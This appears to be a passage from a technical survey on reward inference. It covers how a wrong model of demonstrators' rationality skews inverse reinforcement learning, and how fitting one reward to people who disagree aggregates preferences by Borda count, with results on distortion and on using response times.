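Such an error can also pass every check in the original environment. Suppose the corridor has a reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0.5 in cell 1, and all the experts are optimal but short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5. They go left from cells 1 and 2, because the smaller reward is closer, and right from the other cells. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can explain all of this behaviour, but only with a reward between 0.81 and 1 in cell 1, and demonstrations from more of these experts add support for that wrong estimate.

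Changing the dynamics would reveal it. For example, the experts could choose between cell 1 and a gamble, with the same delay for each. The gamble leads to cell 5 with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a place with no reward. The experts would take the gamble, since 0.7 is more than 0.5, but the inferred reward predicts they would choose cell 1.

Researchers disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator does. Hong and colleagues prove that, with continuous actions, the observer can infer a reward very far from the true one even when the demonstrator's policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one. They consider this case contrived. If the log-probabilities of actions are strongly concave in the reward parameters, the expected squared error of the parameters is at most proportional to the average error of the policy model. In their experiments, with both simulated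 and human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out how far an expert can depart from the standard models before the inference fails. In 2024 they added a measure of how wrong the inferred reward is and concluded that very mild errors in the model of the expert can make the reward very wrong, even if the observer knows the expert's whole policy. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and measure the distance between rewards by squared differences between their parameters. Two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

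Both sides agree that more data cannot replace a better model. Hong and colleagues' bound depends on the policy model's error and does not shrink with more demonstrations. But an approximate correction may be enough. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating short-sighted simulated people as softmax experts led to very poor inferences, but that modeling the right type of bias at the wrong strength often did much better.

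### One reward for people who disagree

Complete pooling has a known limit when the data are comparisons between options, as in training reward models for language models. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a single softmax reward fitted to people who disagree ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that a random person prefers it to another option.

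The proof is short. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons in which people prefer a to b, and suppose that every pair appears equally often. At the maximum of the likelihood, every option a satisfies

Σ_b 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The right-hand side is the Borda count, up to a constant factor. The left-hand side rises with r(a), so an option with a higher count must have a higher reward.

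A Borda count can differ from average utility because a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose that, compared with leaving it out, including the information is worth −1 to 80 per cent of users and +10 to the other 20 per cent. Its average value is +1.2, but with softmax choices at c = 1, users prefer the answer with the information in only 42 per cent of comparisons, and the fitted reward for including it is −0.34. A chatbot that maximises this reward would leave the information out, even if the reward were fitted to more comparisons from the same population.

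The rule does not always work against minorities with strong preferences. If people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, the Borda ranking usually matches the ranking by average utility. But in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since catering to the most extreme users may be dangerous.

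Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person described by such a reward a "mythical user" and calculate how much real users can lose. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same c. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average utility is at least

(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−c))

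times what the method achieves. For c = 5, this ratio is about 2.5. The worst case for a single fitted reward is at least about twice as bad when c is large, and it can grow exponentially with c if the language model must also stay close to its original behaviour. A method that looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons reaches the best possible guarantee.

An analyst can test for hidden disagreement without knowing who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a mean and a variance to the score of each response, then calculated the share of the variation in scores that the responses explained. The share was 0.89 when raters judged only helpfulness, 0.77 when they judged only harmlessness, and 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two sets without labels.

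Response times can supply some of the missing information. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (May 2026), Echenique, Fallah and colleagues model a choice as noisy evidence that builds up to a threshold, so people with stronger preferences decide faster. They prove that suitably weighting choices by response time recovers the population's average preference, even with a single choice per anonymous person. Everyone must have the same threshold, because otherwise a cautious person who takes longer over every decision would seem to have weaker preferences. This amounts to assuming that everyone has the same inverse temperature.

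They also tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They treated the average of separate fits for each person as the correct answer. With 5,000 choices, the cosine between the estimated and correct preferences was about 0.998 with response times. Without response times, it levelled off at about 0.994, so more data could not remove all the error. The remaining error was small in this case, where the preferences had only two dimensions.
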